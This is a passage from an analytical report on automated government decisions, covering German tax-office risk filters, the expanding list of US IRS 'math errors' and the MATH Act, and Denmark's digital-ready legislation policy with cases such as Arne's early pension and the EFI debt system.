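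But an official's carelessness now had longer-lasting consequences. If someone approved an inflated commuting claim, the software took the figure as checked and might accept it again the next year. Before the filter, an official would have seen the claim again. Some tax offices had previously cleared backlogs with "wave-through days", when they skipped the checks for certain returns. The auditors thought the filter did more damage than those days because its gaps were permanent.

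The federal Finance Ministry replied that staff could pull out risky cases, that random and periodic checks added protection, and that the remaining risk was acceptable in minor cases. Tax offices lacked the staff to review every return. The auditors answered that officials hardly ever pulled cases out, and that the law required tax offices to check whether a claim was plausible even for small sums.

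Reading every return for the sake of a few doubtful euros would be a poor use of staff, but the law at the time did not exempt small claims from the duty to investigate. The 2016 act eased this conflict by amending section 88 to let tax offices use risk filters and take administrative efficiency into account. In return, the offices had to make random checks.

Though their share is only 2%, those random checks are the main way to discover what the filter misses, because officials are supposed to examine the whole return whether or not it contains a flag. In 79% of the randomly selected 2009 returns, however, officials had not followed up points that needed clarifying.

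The legal duty did not solve this at once. For its 2020 report, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz examined 1,164 assessments at four tax offices, 488 of which came from the random selection. It found faults in 293 of the 488, or 60%, which left a net total of more than €175,000 in tax uncollected. A fault could be a wrong application of the law or a failure to look into the facts, so 60% is not the share of taxpayers who received the wrong bill. Officials had made inquiries in only one case in five, and had examined the random cases no more thoroughly than those where they only had to deal with a flag.

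This makes the filter harder to correct. The federal and state working groups rely mostly on random cases when they review it. If officials accept a doubtful claim in a random case, it enters the statistics as a claim that needed no correction. The filter then looks more accurate than it is, and the groups have no reason to change the rule that let the claim through.

The state tax office replied that it had since trained its staff, that most of the faulty cases dated from before the training, and that officials were already correcting more returns. It agreed to review its instructions. It rejected the auditors' proposal that section heads should sign off random cases, because this did not fit a national signature scheme then being prepared. Starting with returns for 2018, it had meanwhile cut the share of random cases from 3% to 2%, the rate in the other states.

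Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, describes a similar argument with the state's finance ministry in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025). In 2022 the ministry rejected special quality teams for random cases, saying there was no evidence from across the states that they helped. The ORH pointed out that nobody could have expected such evidence, because only North Rhine-Westphalia had these teams. Two years later the ministry reported that it had covered the subject in meetings and training, and the ORH accepted that the ministry had largely met its concerns.

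Some evidence also supports the filter. For rental income in Baden-Württemberg, the software could assess at most seven properties per taxpayer, and officials had to handle any others without it. The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *IT-Unterstützung für die Finanzämter weiter verbessern* (2020) reports clearly more errors in cases handled without the filter. The auditors concluded that the filter basically worked and should cover every property. However, people with eight or more properties probably have more complicated affairs, which may explain part of the difference.

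### Trustworthy or not

Officials' judgement also directly affects the filter. When the states extended the filter to business income in 2010 and 2011, the software could not yet analyse balance sheets, so officials began sorting taxpayers into three risk classes. The class affects how closely the tax office looks at the next year's return. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) covers 594 taxpayers' cases with 2,256 assessments. Officials considered standard criteria, such as whether someone filed and paid on time, but each chose how to weigh them, so similar taxpayers ended up in different classes.

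Officials then rarely changed a taxpayer's class. A review of the class was due in 1,906 assessments, but only 102 of them (5.4%) led to a new one. The tax office said this was to be expected because taxpayers are generally either trustworthy or not and seldom change. This may be true, but officials did not have to record reviews that changed nothing, so the tax office could not tell whether they had carefully confirmed a class or never reviewed it.

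An assessment can therefore be fully automated and still depend on an official's opinion from years earlier. The auditors wanted to phase out the manual classes and have software weigh the criteria by fixed rules. This would treat similar taxpayers more alike, but it would also require somebody to decide how much a late payment should count against every taxpayer.

### The errors behind an average

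A target for the automation rate creates a further difficulty. In an invented example, a state receives 1,000,000 returns a year. Its filter sends the simplest 20%, or 200,000 returns, to full automation, and 1% of these assessments are wrong, which makes 2,000 errors.

The finance minister then sets a target of 40%. To reach it, the working group loosens the cut-offs and admits another 200,000 returns. These are harder, and the computer gets 3% of them wrong, which raises the total number of errors from 2,000 to 8,000. The average error rate across all 400,000 automated returns is still only 2%, so a minister who sees the average may think the system is doing nearly as well as before. The 3% rate is the useful figure for deciding whether to admit the extra returns.

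Even 3% is not necessarily too high. Automation prevents 4,000 errors if officials would have got 5% of the same returns wrong, but adds 4,000 if they would have got only 1% wrong. The state can find out only by having officials examine some of the newly admitted returns properly and counting the results separately. A 2% random check would cover about 4,000 returns and find about 120 errors, enough to notice. With checks like those in Rhineland-Palatinate, many of the 120 might go unrecorded.

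### Kassel: an assessment without a return

In 2025 the tax office in Kassel, Hesse, began drafting assessments for people who had not filed a return. The pilot's name translates as "The tax office now does your taxes". It covered 2024 income tax for people whose tax data the office already held in full, according to the Hessisches Ministerium der Finanzen's *Gerecht, innovativ und leistungsstark* (2026). The ministry aims to make returns unnecessary for this group.

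*Die Steuer macht das Amt* (2026), a motion by the Christian Democrats in the Bremische Bürgerschaft, Bremen's parliament, describes the procedure. The tax office sent a standard proposal to people who had to file but had missed the deadline, and treated anyone who did not object as having agreed. About 75% accepted the proposal unchanged. Taxpayers in Bremen waited an average of 56 days for an assessment in 2025, and the Christian Democrats want the state to adopt the model at once.

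The argument for it is that many employees' tax cases are standard. Employers already report wages, and many employees go for years without claiming any expenses above the statutory flat-rate allowances. Their returns mostly repeat information the tax office already has, and a proposal is friendlier than a reminder followed by a penalty.

A tax office cannot easily tell whose data are complete. It can see that an employee earned €40,000, but it may have no record that she changed jobs and now drives 60 kilometres to work. If she misses the letter or assumes that the office has included everything, she pays too much. *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun* (Pappelbaum, 2025) reported that VLH, an association that helps members with their returns, supported the pilot in principle but warned of possible disadvantages for taxpayers. The 75% apparently includes people who never replied, so it does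 not show whether the proposals were right. To find out, Hesse would have to ask a sample of these people about their expenses.

The pilot has grown quickly. Hamburg, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, Schleswig-Holstein and Thuringia joined in 2026. By 19 June, Hesse alone had sent more than 200,000 proposals to employees and pensioners without a tax adviser, according to ntv's *Mehr als 200.000 Steuer-Vorschläge an Bürger verschickt* (2026). Hesse's ministry expected the five states to reach about 500,000 people that year, while Moschinski's *Ämter übernehmen die Steuererklärung* (2026) gives a figure of about one million nationwide.

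Since 1 July 2026 taxpayers have had an alternative in the app MeinELSTER+. According to the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen's *Es geht los* (2026), the app shows them a prefilled return for 2025 with a preview of the assessment, which they can submit with one click. Nothing is filed unless they submit it, whereas ignoring the letter from Kassel counted as agreeing to an assessment.

Both models work better when the tax office has more information in advance, and the 2026 tax bill would require employers to supply much more data. A business response to the bill, published by the insurers' association GDV, objects that this would shift paperwork from tax offices to firms and increase employers' liability for payroll tax.

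## United States tax: the growing list of "math errors"

Parliament let HMRC use a computer for any function of a tax officer. The US Congress instead keeps a list of mistakes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, may correct without first giving the taxpayer a chance to go to court. In 1926 the power covered only arithmetic mistakes, but by the end of 2025 the list had grown to 27 categories. Tax professionals still call all of them "math errors", including one that depends on which parent a child lives with.

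### Two ways to add tax

Both procedures are in the U.S. Congress' *Internal Revenue Code § 6213*. Normally, if the IRS thinks someone owes more than their return shows, it must send a notice of deficiency. The taxpayer then has 90 days, or 150 if the notice goes abroad, to petition the Tax Court, where people can dispute a tax bill before paying it. The IRS may not assess the tax (formally record it as owed) or start collecting it until that time runs out or the court's decision is final.

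If the mistake is on the list, the IRS may assess the extra tax at once, and its notice gives no right to petition the Tax Court. The taxpayer has 60 days from the date the IRS sends the notice to ask it to cancel the assessment, and during that time the IRS may not seize money or sue for it. If the request arrives on time, the IRS must cancel the assessment and, if it still wants the tax, start again with a notice of deficiency.

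This is an unusually generous form of review on request, because American taxpayers can in effect move their cases from the computer to a person just by objecting on time. The hospital patient who objects to HMRC's £100 penalty, by contrast, has to prove an excuse. According to the IRS's staff manual, *General Math Error Procedures* (2026), the objection can be oral and needs no evidence. An objection without evidence goes to the examination department, and the taxpayer can appeal against its decision before the IRS issues a notice of deficiency.

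But they need to know this and act within 60 days. Peters (2026) notes in *A Flashlight in the Black Box of Tax* that the IRS has sent many of these notices automatically, without anyone reviewing them. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the assessment stands, possibly without anyone ever having looked at the case.

### From bad sums to custody records

Congress originally meant "math errors" to cover mistakes like 2 + 2 = 5, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Why Correctible Error Authority Raises Significant Taxpayer Rights Concerns*. The service, an office within the IRS led by the National Taxpayer Advocate, helps taxpayers and reports to Congress on their problems.

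The first big expansion came in 1976, when Congress added "clerical" errors and defined five categories: wrong arithmetic, misuse of an IRS table, entries that contradict each other, missing information needed to support an entry, and deductions or credits above a fixed legal limit. An official could find any of these with only the return, the tax tables and the legal limits. The same act gave taxpayers new protection by creating the 60-day right and requiring the IRS to explain the error in its notice.

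Most of the later additions concern tax credits, which reduce a person's tax. Some credits are refundable, so the IRS pays out whatever is left of the credit once the tax reaches zero.

| Year | What Congress added | Where the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Missing taxpayer numbers for the earned income tax credit, child care costs and dependents | The return |
| 1996 | Earned income credit claimed on self-employment earnings without paying self-employment tax on them | The return or IRS payment records |
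| 1997 | Missing taxpayer numbers for the child tax credit and education credits | The return |
| 1997 | Missing information from people who had made an improper claim for the earned income credit before | The return, read with IRS records of earlier years |
| 1998 | Taxpayer numbers that do not match the issuer's records, or that show a person to be the wrong age for a credit | A government database |
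| 2001 | Earned income credit claimed by a parent whom a child support registry lists as not having custody | A government database |
| 2009 | Errors in claiming or repaying a credit for first-time homebuyers | Attached documents, earlier returns and a government database |
| 2015 | Expired taxpayer numbers, and claims for child or college credits during a ban | IRS records |
| 2020 | Pandemic payments claimed with a number that shows the wrong age | A government database |
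| 2022 | Missing documents or identification numbers for home energy improvements and clean vehicles | The return, if the entry is blank |

Congress added five more categories of math error in 2025. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Continue to Limit the IRS's Use of "Math Error Authority"* (2025) counted 22, and the service's *Purple Book* (2026), its annual list of proposals to Congress, counted 27. The IRS now lists the tax law of 4 July 2025 among the legal authorities in its math error manual.

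The most important step was probably in 1998, when Congress added a sentence under which the IRS treats a taxpayer number as missing if the information on the return differs from the issuer's records. Without changing the wording of the 1996 and 1997 number checks, this extended them from blank boxes, which are visible on the return, to errors that can be found only by comparing the return with another agency's data.

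New credits explain many of the additions. Congress created the child tax credit in 1997 and added a number check for it in the same act. It added similar checks with the stimulus payments of 2008 and 2020, the homebuyer credit in 2009 and the clean vehicle credit in 2022. A new credit needs some check against false claims, and correction by computer is the cheapest kind. The 1997 rule on earlier improper claims and the 2015 bans deal with people who claim a credit again after the IRS has refused it. The 2001 addition covers separated parents who claim a child living with the other parent.

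Congress has also removed categories from the list, though far fewer than it has added. In 2014 it deleted three that belonged to credits from 2008 and 2009, including most of the homebuyer checks.

### Two digits in the wrong order

In a hypothetical example, a single mother earning $22,000 claims about $6,000 in refundable credits for her son. Most of it is the earned income tax credit, which supplements low wages. She types two digits of his Social Security number in the wrong order on the return.

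The IRS computer finds that the number does not match the Social Security Administration's records, so it treats the number as missing, disallows the credits and cuts her refund by $6,000. Nobody has doubted that she has a son or that he lives with her. The explanation on her notice is "a dependent's Social Security number is missing or invalid", which is typical according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025).

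If she phones on day 50 to say she disagrees, the IRS has to reverse the correction. If she reads out the right number, that may settle the matter. If she only insists that the notice is wrong, her case goes to an examiner, and if she and the examiner still disagree, she can eventually take it to the Tax Court without paying first.

If the mother phones on day 70 instead, the IRS no longer has to reverse anything. Its manual still allows staff to restore the credits if she can show that the number was a slip. If they refuse, she has to file a formal claim for a refund and then sue in a federal district court or the Court of Federal Claims to get credits she was entitled to all along. A taxpayer can sometimes dispute a bill at a hearing before the IRS collects a debt by force, but Peters points out that this seldom helps with refundable credits, because a smaller refund leaves no debt to collect.

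Taxpayers also have less than sixty days in practice, because time in the post counts and it can be hard to reach the IRS by phone. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* reports that IRS employees answered only 32% of all calls. On 18 April 2025 the agency had 3.8 million letters and amended returns waiting, and it was slow to review replies to math error notices, among other items.

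Families like this one receive a disproportionate share of the notices, though Peters does not think the IRS targets them. Credits for people on low incomes come with many of the conditions on the list, so claimants have more ways to make a listed mistake. They are also less likely to have an adviser who knows about the 60 days.

### Reversals and unreadable notices

The IRS typically sends several million math error notices a year, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The pandemic added many more. People who had not received their full stimulus payment could claim the rest on their tax return as a "recovery rebate credit", and the IRS compared the claim with its record of what it had already paid. In August 2021 the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, wrote that millions of notices adjusting this credit had omitted critical information. Some did not mention the taxpayer's right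 to dispute the change within 60 days. This omission mattered because the IRS's record of sending a payment does not prove that it arrived.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's best evidence on wrong corrections concerns dependents' numbers like the one in the example. For its 2011 report, the service studied a statistically valid sample of tax year 2009 accounts in which the IRS had reversed all or part of such a correction. The IRS had reversed its correction, at least partly, in 55% of the returns on which it had assessed more tax. The service also found that the IRS could have resolved 56% of the errors using information it already held, such as the right number on the previous year's return.

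If the 56% applies to the reversed corrections, as the sample suggests, the IRS could have avoided about 31 of every 100 assessments by checking its own files.

The true error rate may be higher or lower than the 55% reversal rate. The IRS has to cancel an assessment when the taxpayer objects on time, so some reversals may have gone to people who were not entitled to the money. But people who threw the notice away or missed the deadline do not appear among the reversals, and some of them were presumably right. The figure also does not cover arithmetic mistakes, where the computer is much more likely to be correct. Still, it shows that a mismatched number is poor evidence that a family has claimed a child it should not have.

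The quality of the notices affects how many people object. In 1976 Congress gave an example of the explanation it expected, which the IRS paraphrased this way: the taxpayer had entered six dependents on one line but listed seven on another, so the IRS was using six and asked for corrected information if there was one more. About forty years later, the actual notice for this mistake told taxpayers that they had listed the wrong number of exemptions, miscalculated the total, or both, and left them to work out which. The vagueness was avoidable, because a computer that has found a contradiction between two lines already has the information for a clear notice.

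### The Treasury asks for the pen

Adding a category requires an act of Congress. The Treasury, the department to which the IRS belongs, has asked several times for power to do it by regulation. The Obama administration made the proposal, for example in its revenue proposals of February 2015, and the first Trump administration repeated it. The Treasury called the new class of mistakes "correctible errors". It would have covered three situations:

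- The return does not match a government database.
- The taxpayer has exceeded a lifetime limit on a deduction or credit.
- The taxpayer has left out documents that a statute requires.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's 2026 proposals later described the request as also covering any third-party database that the Treasury names in regulations.

The Treasury has a serious argument about cost. The math error procedure is cheaper and simpler than a notice of deficiency, and staff time matters when the IRS receives over 160 million individual returns a year. Supporters also presented the proposal as a way to reduce improper payments of the earned income credit, which the IRS put at $15.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, or 27.3% of the money paid out. If the normal procedure costs too much to use for a $500 mistake, the alternative may be to let the mistake go.

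The Advocate replies that the savings come from skipping questions that someone should ask. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Correctible Error Authority Part 2* supports this with two categories that Congress had approved.

In 2001 Congress allowed the IRS to use the Federal Case Registry of Child Support Orders to deny the earned income credit to a parent listed as not having custody. It also required a study of the registry before the power took effect in 2004. The study found that up to 40% of the cases selected only from registry data were wrong. For example, a court order may say that a child lives with the father even though the child has since moved in with the mother, who can then claim the credit. The category was on the list of math errors, but the IRS did not use the power.

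Buyers claiming the homebuyer credit had to attach a settlement statement, a record of the sale, and the IRS could correct the return if the statement was missing. This requirement caused trouble because the agency at first rejected statements that lacked a full address or both parties' signatures, then learned that some states did not require these. The IRS estimated that problems with the credit delayed more than 128,000 returns in the 2011 filing season. The Advocate's office had 4,299 related cases by 30 April, up from 669 in the same period a year earlier.

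Checking whether a document is attached is a yes-or-no question, but judging whether it is good enough can require someone to read it and know the local law. The Advocate accepted automatic correction when a return had nothing resembling a settlement statement attached, but wanted the normal procedure for everything else. German auditors found a similar difference between checking a number and understanding a taxpayer's description of an expense.

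Her office also objected to the Dependent Database, a system that combines several sources with rules to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong. The service had seen taxpayers who qualified even though their returns broke nearly all of the rules. Such a score is a reasonable way to choose returns for audit, because an auditor then asks for the facts. If the IRS used the score to assess tax directly, some people would lose money because they resembled others who did not qualify. In fiscal year 2016, the IRS's filters for suspicious refunds held up more than 2.1 million payments, and 53% were false positives.

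The Advocate supports keeping the math error procedure for lifetime limits, age limits, missing schedules and mismatches with reliable government data. The disagreement is largely about who decides that the data are reliable. The Taxpayer Advocate Service argues that "Treasury and the IRS should not be the sole arbiters". The IRS saves money each time it declares a database reliable, so it has an incentive to overestimate reliability.

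The registry shows that keeping the list in Congress does not guarantee good choices. The safeguard in that case was the study. In 2025 the Taxpayer Advocate Service proposed requiring such a study for any new data, with a public report on their reliability, before the IRS uses them for these assessments. It also wanted the IRS to search its own records before sending a notice, and not to use these assessments when somebody has to evaluate a document. These conditions would probably help the mother in the example more than a rule about which branch of government writes the list.

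### How revenue estimates reward a longer list

Congress has its own reasons to extend the list, including revenue. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the Treasury estimated that the correctible error proposal would raise a significant amount. Such estimates can make wrong corrections look like a benefit.

Suppose a new database check would stop 100,000 claims of $1,000 each, and that 30,000 of the families are entitled to the money. If 10,000 of those families object in time and nobody else does, the government keeps $90 million, including $20 million that belongs to the 20,000 entitled families who did not object. An accurate forecast of receipts would include the whole $90 million. A clearer notice that brought in another 10,000 valid objections would lower the forecast to $80 million.

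The same arithmetic applies when Congress creates a credit. Adding a category of math error to the bill lowers the credit's expected cost, which may help it pass. The dates in the table fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Congress simply wanted to prevent fraud. The Advocate has asked for estimates that also count the later costs, such as reopened audits and extra cases for her office.

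### The MATH Act

In 2025 Congress passed a law on math error notices, the Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 119–39*, 2025). The House approved it by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent. Its official date is 25 November 2025, and the House Ways and Means Committee announced the signing on 1 December.

Under the Act, a notice must describe the error in plain language, name the line of the return where it occurred and cite the relevant section of the tax code. It must also show how the correction changes each affected figure, such as income, credits and the refund. The deadline for objecting must appear in bold 14-point type next to the taxpayer's address on the first page. The IRS may no longer send a list of possible errors without identifying which one it found. If it reverses a correction, it must explain the reversal.

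For the mother in the example, a proper notice would identify the line with her son's number and give the last day to object. She could then check the number against his Social Security card and phone the same afternoon.

The Act does not change the list of math errors or the 60-day deadline. It does not require the IRS to look for the right number in last year's return before cutting a refund. Nor does it require an IRS agent to review each taxpayer's file, although Peters writes that it does, so the IRS can still fully automate the notices. She is right that taxpayers have few ways to enforce the new rules. If the IRS sends a defective notice and the 60 days pass, the Act does not extend the deadline or restore access to the Tax Court.

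The new standard applies only to notices sent after 25 November 2026, after that year's main filing season, so most notices sent in 2026 did not have to meet it. The IRS had until late May to let people object in writing, electronically, by phone or in person. In June the Taxpayer Advocate Service still listed better math error notices and procedures for reversing assessments among its objectives for the coming fiscal year. Its *National Taxpayer Advocate's Introductory Remarks*, published with those objectives, warned that success "is not simply how many transactions can be automated".

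The IRS revised its math error manual on 19 November 2026, with effect from 15 December. The new edition's list of legal authorities includes section 6213, which the MATH Act amended, but does not name the Act. A new paragraph tells staff not to treat a request that arrives after 60 days as a protest. Another part of the manual still tells them to correct the account if a late taxpayer sends proof. The outcome for a taxpayer who phones on day 70 may therefore depend on whether the employee knows both passages.

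The Act also orders a trial of sending notices by certified or registered mail, because a clear notice doesn't help a taxpayer who never receives it. The Advocate had wanted the IRS to send all math error notices this way. The IRS has until late May 2027 to run the trial and report to Congress on how many assessments it reversed for each type of error. Those figures could give Congress a reason to remove a category from the list.

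## Denmark: writing laws so that computers can apply them

German law lets most authorities fully automate a decision only if it involves no discretion. The Danish parliament, the Folketing, set out to write laws that leave less discretion. On 16 January 2018 all its parties agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready" from 1 July, meaning authorities can apply it wholly or partly by computer. The parties complained that exceptions and vague concepts in existing laws confused citizens, slowed down cases and made public IT projects late and expensive, according to *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*, the English text from the government's digitisation agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen.

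Under this policy, lawmakers turn a decision into a routine one by changing the rule. Justesen and Plesner (2018) point out in *From discretion to algorithms* that to save money by giving routine work to machines, public organisations first need more routine work, which they get by taking discretion out of the law.

### The seven principles

A ministry drafting a bill has to consider seven principles:

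- Rules should be simple and clear.
- Authorities should be able to communicate digitally, with another channel for people who cannot.
- Authorities should be able to process cases automatically, in whole or in part.
- Different laws should share concepts and reuse data that the state already holds.
- Authorities should handle data safely.
- Authorities should use existing public IT, such as Digital Post, the mailbox for official letters.
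- Authorities should be able to use IT to prevent fraud and errors.

"Simple and clear" means precise as well as plainly worded. *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark* (Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt, 2025) gives the example of replacing "most of the year" with "more than 250 calendar days a year". A program can apply the new wording, and a citizen can check it. But the new wording is also stricter. "Most of the year" would ordinarily start at 183 days, so somebody with 200 days qualifies under the old wording but not the new one.

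The principle on shared data can also affect which concepts a law uses. If no register matches the concept a ministry has in mind, the agreement suggests considering a similar one for which data exist. The outcome of a case may then depend on which data the state already records.

Under the agreement, ministries should use objective criteria only where they make sense and no professional discretion is needed, which excludes cases about a child's welfare, for instance. Where some people need special consideration, a ministry should consider adding a residual category to the objective ones. However, Røhl and colleagues note that official guidance also encourages ministries to look for parts of discretionary work that could become objective rules, for example by analysing officials' past decisions.

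All seven principles still apply. The 2018 guidance, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om digitaliseringsklar lovgivning*, was in force in January 2026 and now belongs to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. In its 2025 review of the policy, *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning*, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen accepts that there can be good professional reasons to depart from objective criteria. Its web page *What is digital-ready legislation?* is stricter, stating that ministries should depart from the principles only for specific considerations such as the best interests of the child.

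Other governments have adopted similar checks, including Germany, Norway and, from 2025, the European Commission. According to APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), Austria introduced a "Digi-Ready-Check" for its ministries in August 2026, with questions about reusing data and automating procedures.

### What happens to a bill

A small secretariat in the digitisation agency reads the government's legislative programme and asks ministries for the drafts that seem likely to affect administration, IT or citizens. A ministry should send its draft six weeks before the public consultation. The secretariat replies with recommendations, and the ministry decides what to do with them. For just under 20 important bills a year, the secretariat offers advice earlier.

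The ministry must also write about automation in the explanatory notes that accompany the bill. Under Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018), the notes should state whether the bill follows the principles. If the ministry keeps an official's discretion where objective criteria were possible, it has to name the interest it is protecting and explain why it could not protect that interest within the principles.

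The secretariat cannot stop a bill. Røhl and colleagues report that it has had four or five full-time staff over the years, and that a law which ignores the principles is still valid. As far as they know, no ministry has ever faced a sanction for a poor assessment. Much of the detail in Danish law is in executive orders, which ministries issue under an act. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Pixivejledning om digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2022), these orders must follow the principles too, but the secretariat does not normally screen them.

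The best figures come from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021). In the first two parliamentary sessions, the secretariat responded to 218 of 519 bills. Ministries sent 26 of 118 drafts on time in 2018–19 and only 10 of 100 in 2019–20. The agency partly attributed this to the election of June 2019. The secretariat judged automated processing relevant to 52% of the drafts it received in the second session, and found that 31% followed the principle, up from 9% a year earlier.

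Ministries fully adopted the secretariat's recommendations in more than a third of cases and ignored them in about a quarter. The secretariat was scoring its own influence, but the pattern fits ministries following its advice when it suits them. Senior officials told the evaluators that politicians have often settled the important choices in a political agreement before anyone drafts a bill.

### A question a register can answer

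Many Danish authorities require people to apply for things through an online form. Until 2023, each authority decided what information to rely on when someone asked for an exemption, so the same person could meet different rules at different offices. A law passed that year lets people who are exempt from Digital Post skip the online form on that ground alone. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen presents this as a model of digital-ready legislation, because an authority can now answer a yes-or-no question without using discretion. People still have to ask for the exemption, and the service's rules must allow another way to apply.

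This helps an old man who has no computer and is already exempt from Digital Post. He no longer has to explain himself to every office, and what he is granted no longer depends on how strict the clerk is.

A woman with a brain injury may be able to open a letter on her phone but unable to complete a long benefit form. Because she has never needed an exemption from Digital Post, the register wrongly indicates that she can manage the form. She is no worse off than before if the office still considers her circumstances, but if it relies on the register alone, she loses the chance to explain them.

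The Folketing did something similar for environmental zones, where older diesel lorries, buses and vans must have a particle filter. Cameras read the number plates and a computer checks them against the vehicle register. The register lists a van's owner but not who was driving it, so the law makes the owner liable unless the driver accepts responsibility. An owner who lent the van to somebody dishonest therefore has to pay. Hauliers got rid of a windscreen sticker they disliked, and the police no longer had to rely on fairly random checks.

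### Arne's pension

A much harder case was the early pension for people worn out by long working lives, which the Social Democrats promised before the 2019 election. Their campaign featured Arne Juhl, a 59-year-old brewery worker. The party wanted objective criteria and a right to the pension, so the law counts years in the labour market instead of having officials judge how worn out each applicant is.

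In 2022 a person needed 42 years in the labour market by the age of 61 to retire one year early, 43 years to retire two years early and 44 to retire three years early. Counting starts at 16. A roofer who had worked without a break since he was 20 had 41 years and did not qualify, even if his health was poor. A healthy office worker who began at 17 had 44 years and could retire three years early. Part-time workers do fairly well, because since 1978 an adult has earned a full year by paying two-thirds of a full year's pension contributions.

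It would be unfair to blame the computer for the roofer's result, since any fixed number of years leaves somebody just below it.

 An individual assessment might have helped him, but he would have had to prove his bad knees to an official.

Even counting the years was difficult. The main source was the register of ATP, a compulsory pension scheme dating from 1964. Before September 1977 nobody under 18 paid into it, so it lacked the first years of work of people who had started at 16, as many of the intended pensioners had. Far more applicants than expected needed other evidence, often from the National Archives. Staff there had to search largely by hand and had no legal power to put pension cases first. Waiting could cost applicants money, because the pension's starting date depended on when they applied. In November 2021 the Folketing changed the law to give pension cases priority, and the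 archives received 12.1 million kroner for the work.

The rules also grew. Apprentices, self-employed people, parents on leave and people who had worked abroad all needed their own formulas, and an executive order added another 64 sections. Officials also had to use discretion again, to judge whether old papers made a claim probable. In 2023 the national appeals board ruled on five cases and corrected the pension authority's reading of the rules in every one. One applicant, who had shown that their teenage wages matched the average in construction, was entitled to all three years. The cases show that the authority itself had trouble with the "objective" rules, though they don't give an error rate, because there were only five and they were chosen for a ruling of principle.

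The six-week procedure did little to prevent this. The government reached its political agreement on 10 October 2020, opened the public consultation on 4 November and introduced the bill on 18 November, the day the consultation closed. The secretariat had an unusually short time to comment.

One mistake from those weeks still affects payments. Extra earnings can reduce the pension. ATP, which runs the payments, advised the ministry to count income in the month when it is taxed, because the income register always shows that month. The ministry agreed but forgot to correct the bill's explanatory notes, which referred to the month when the person did the work. Officials later concluded that they could not ignore the notes. The computer now has to assume the month when the work was done, so it can calculate the payment only provisionally.

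Røhl and colleagues reconstructed all this from the legislation, its preparatory documents and correspondence they obtained from the authorities. They conclude that rules cannot be both simple and objective when the lives they cover are complicated. They studied only one case, and a pension that depends on teenage jobs in the 1970s is a harder case than most.

A one-off payment in 2020 went more smoothly. The state gave 1,000 kroner to about 2.2 million people who had received a pension, student grant or other listed benefit that April. It paid most of them automatically, using recent facts already on file, and anyone the register had missed could apply.

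### Who ends up choosing

Supporters of digital-ready legislation can say that it treats like cases alike, gives quick answers and lets people work out their rights in advance. They can also say that it lets voters see where the line is drawn. The Folketing voted on the 42-year requirement, whereas Australia's government used software to change how it calculated welfare debts, without a parliamentary vote.

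Plesner and Justesen's later paper, *The Double Darkness of Digitalization* (2022), gives some reason to doubt that parliament makes all the choices. They analysed official documents and 19 interviews, twelve with managers in the state administration before the policy took effect and seven with lawyers, technical specialists and others in 2019.

They found responsibility was scattered. An agency manager said ministry lawyers tended to think digitisation had nothing to do with them. A mathematician described meeting a political representative every ten days or so to work out a model. Somebody in such meetings has to choose which data will represent what the politicians care about, and this choice can determine who qualifies. A lawyer described IT developers sending the legal experts 500 slides, giving them a week to object, and then telling a manager that the lawyers thought it looked good,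 apart from some reservations.

Plesner and Justesen saw no sign that anyone was hiding anything. People were busy and assumed that someone else had made the political decision. The study does not measure how often this happens, because the second group of interviewees came through personal referrals and the researchers did not study the parliamentary stage. Its findings fit the Dutch experience, in which developers and legal staff had to decide what vague terms would mean in code.

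Lawyers have had other objections. In his slides *Political and Systemic Push for the Pre Acceptance of Digital and AI* (2023), the legal scholar Michael Gøtze criticises the agreement for its lack of public discussion and review mechanisms. The agency has reviewed the policy twice, but both times it was evaluating its own work. In 2018 the think tank Justitia wanted the guidance to make authorities responsible for identifying cases unsuited to automation. Lisbeth Bech Poulsen, a member of parliament, took up the demand in a question recorded in Folketinget's *Svar på Finansudvalgets spørgsmål nr. 289 (alm. del)* (2018). Such a duty would help the woman with the brain injury, because her problem appears only when somebody looks at her case.

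### EFI and the debts with bad data

Denmark had already had problems with a computer system that had to apply complicated laws. EFI, short for a Danish name meaning "one shared collection system", was supposed to collect debts to the state automatically. The tax authority began using it in 2013, and the government shut it down in September 2015 after finding that the system had collected some debts unlawfully. That month the state's law firm, Kammeradvokaten, completed a legal analysis of how EFI withheld wages, imposed payment plans and calculated what debtors could afford. *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* lists the analysis among its sources.

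Olsen, the head of the secretariat, describes two problems with Danish public debt in the presentation *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone*. Different types of debt had different interest rates, time limits, fees, rights of appeal and rules on withholding wages. The data on individual debts were incomplete and inconsistent.

The complexity of the rules supports the case for digital-ready legislation. A program or a clerk applying several sets of rules to several kinds of debt can go wrong in many ways. If the Folketing had given all debts the same time limit, EFI would have needed only one rule for time limits instead of many.

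Simpler rules would not have supplied a missing date, though. The secretariat comments on draft laws and does not check finished software. One of Plesner and Justesen's interviewees thought the designers of a large system that produced legally incorrect results had assumed that the suppliers or the legal department were handling the legal requirements. A clearer statute makes such a mistake less likely, but someone still has to check that the program follows it.

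The Folketing later passed a law to help move old debts into EFI's successor, PSRM. When there is reasonable doubt about the data on a debt, the law lets the Ministry of Taxation rely on standard assumptions. It also postpones the expiry of these debts and makes it easier to withhold wages automatically. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen uses the law as an example of digital-ready legislation and describes it as "harmonising the use of incorrect data". In the agency's view, the alternatives were to give up a considerable amount of money or to have staff go through several million debts by hand.

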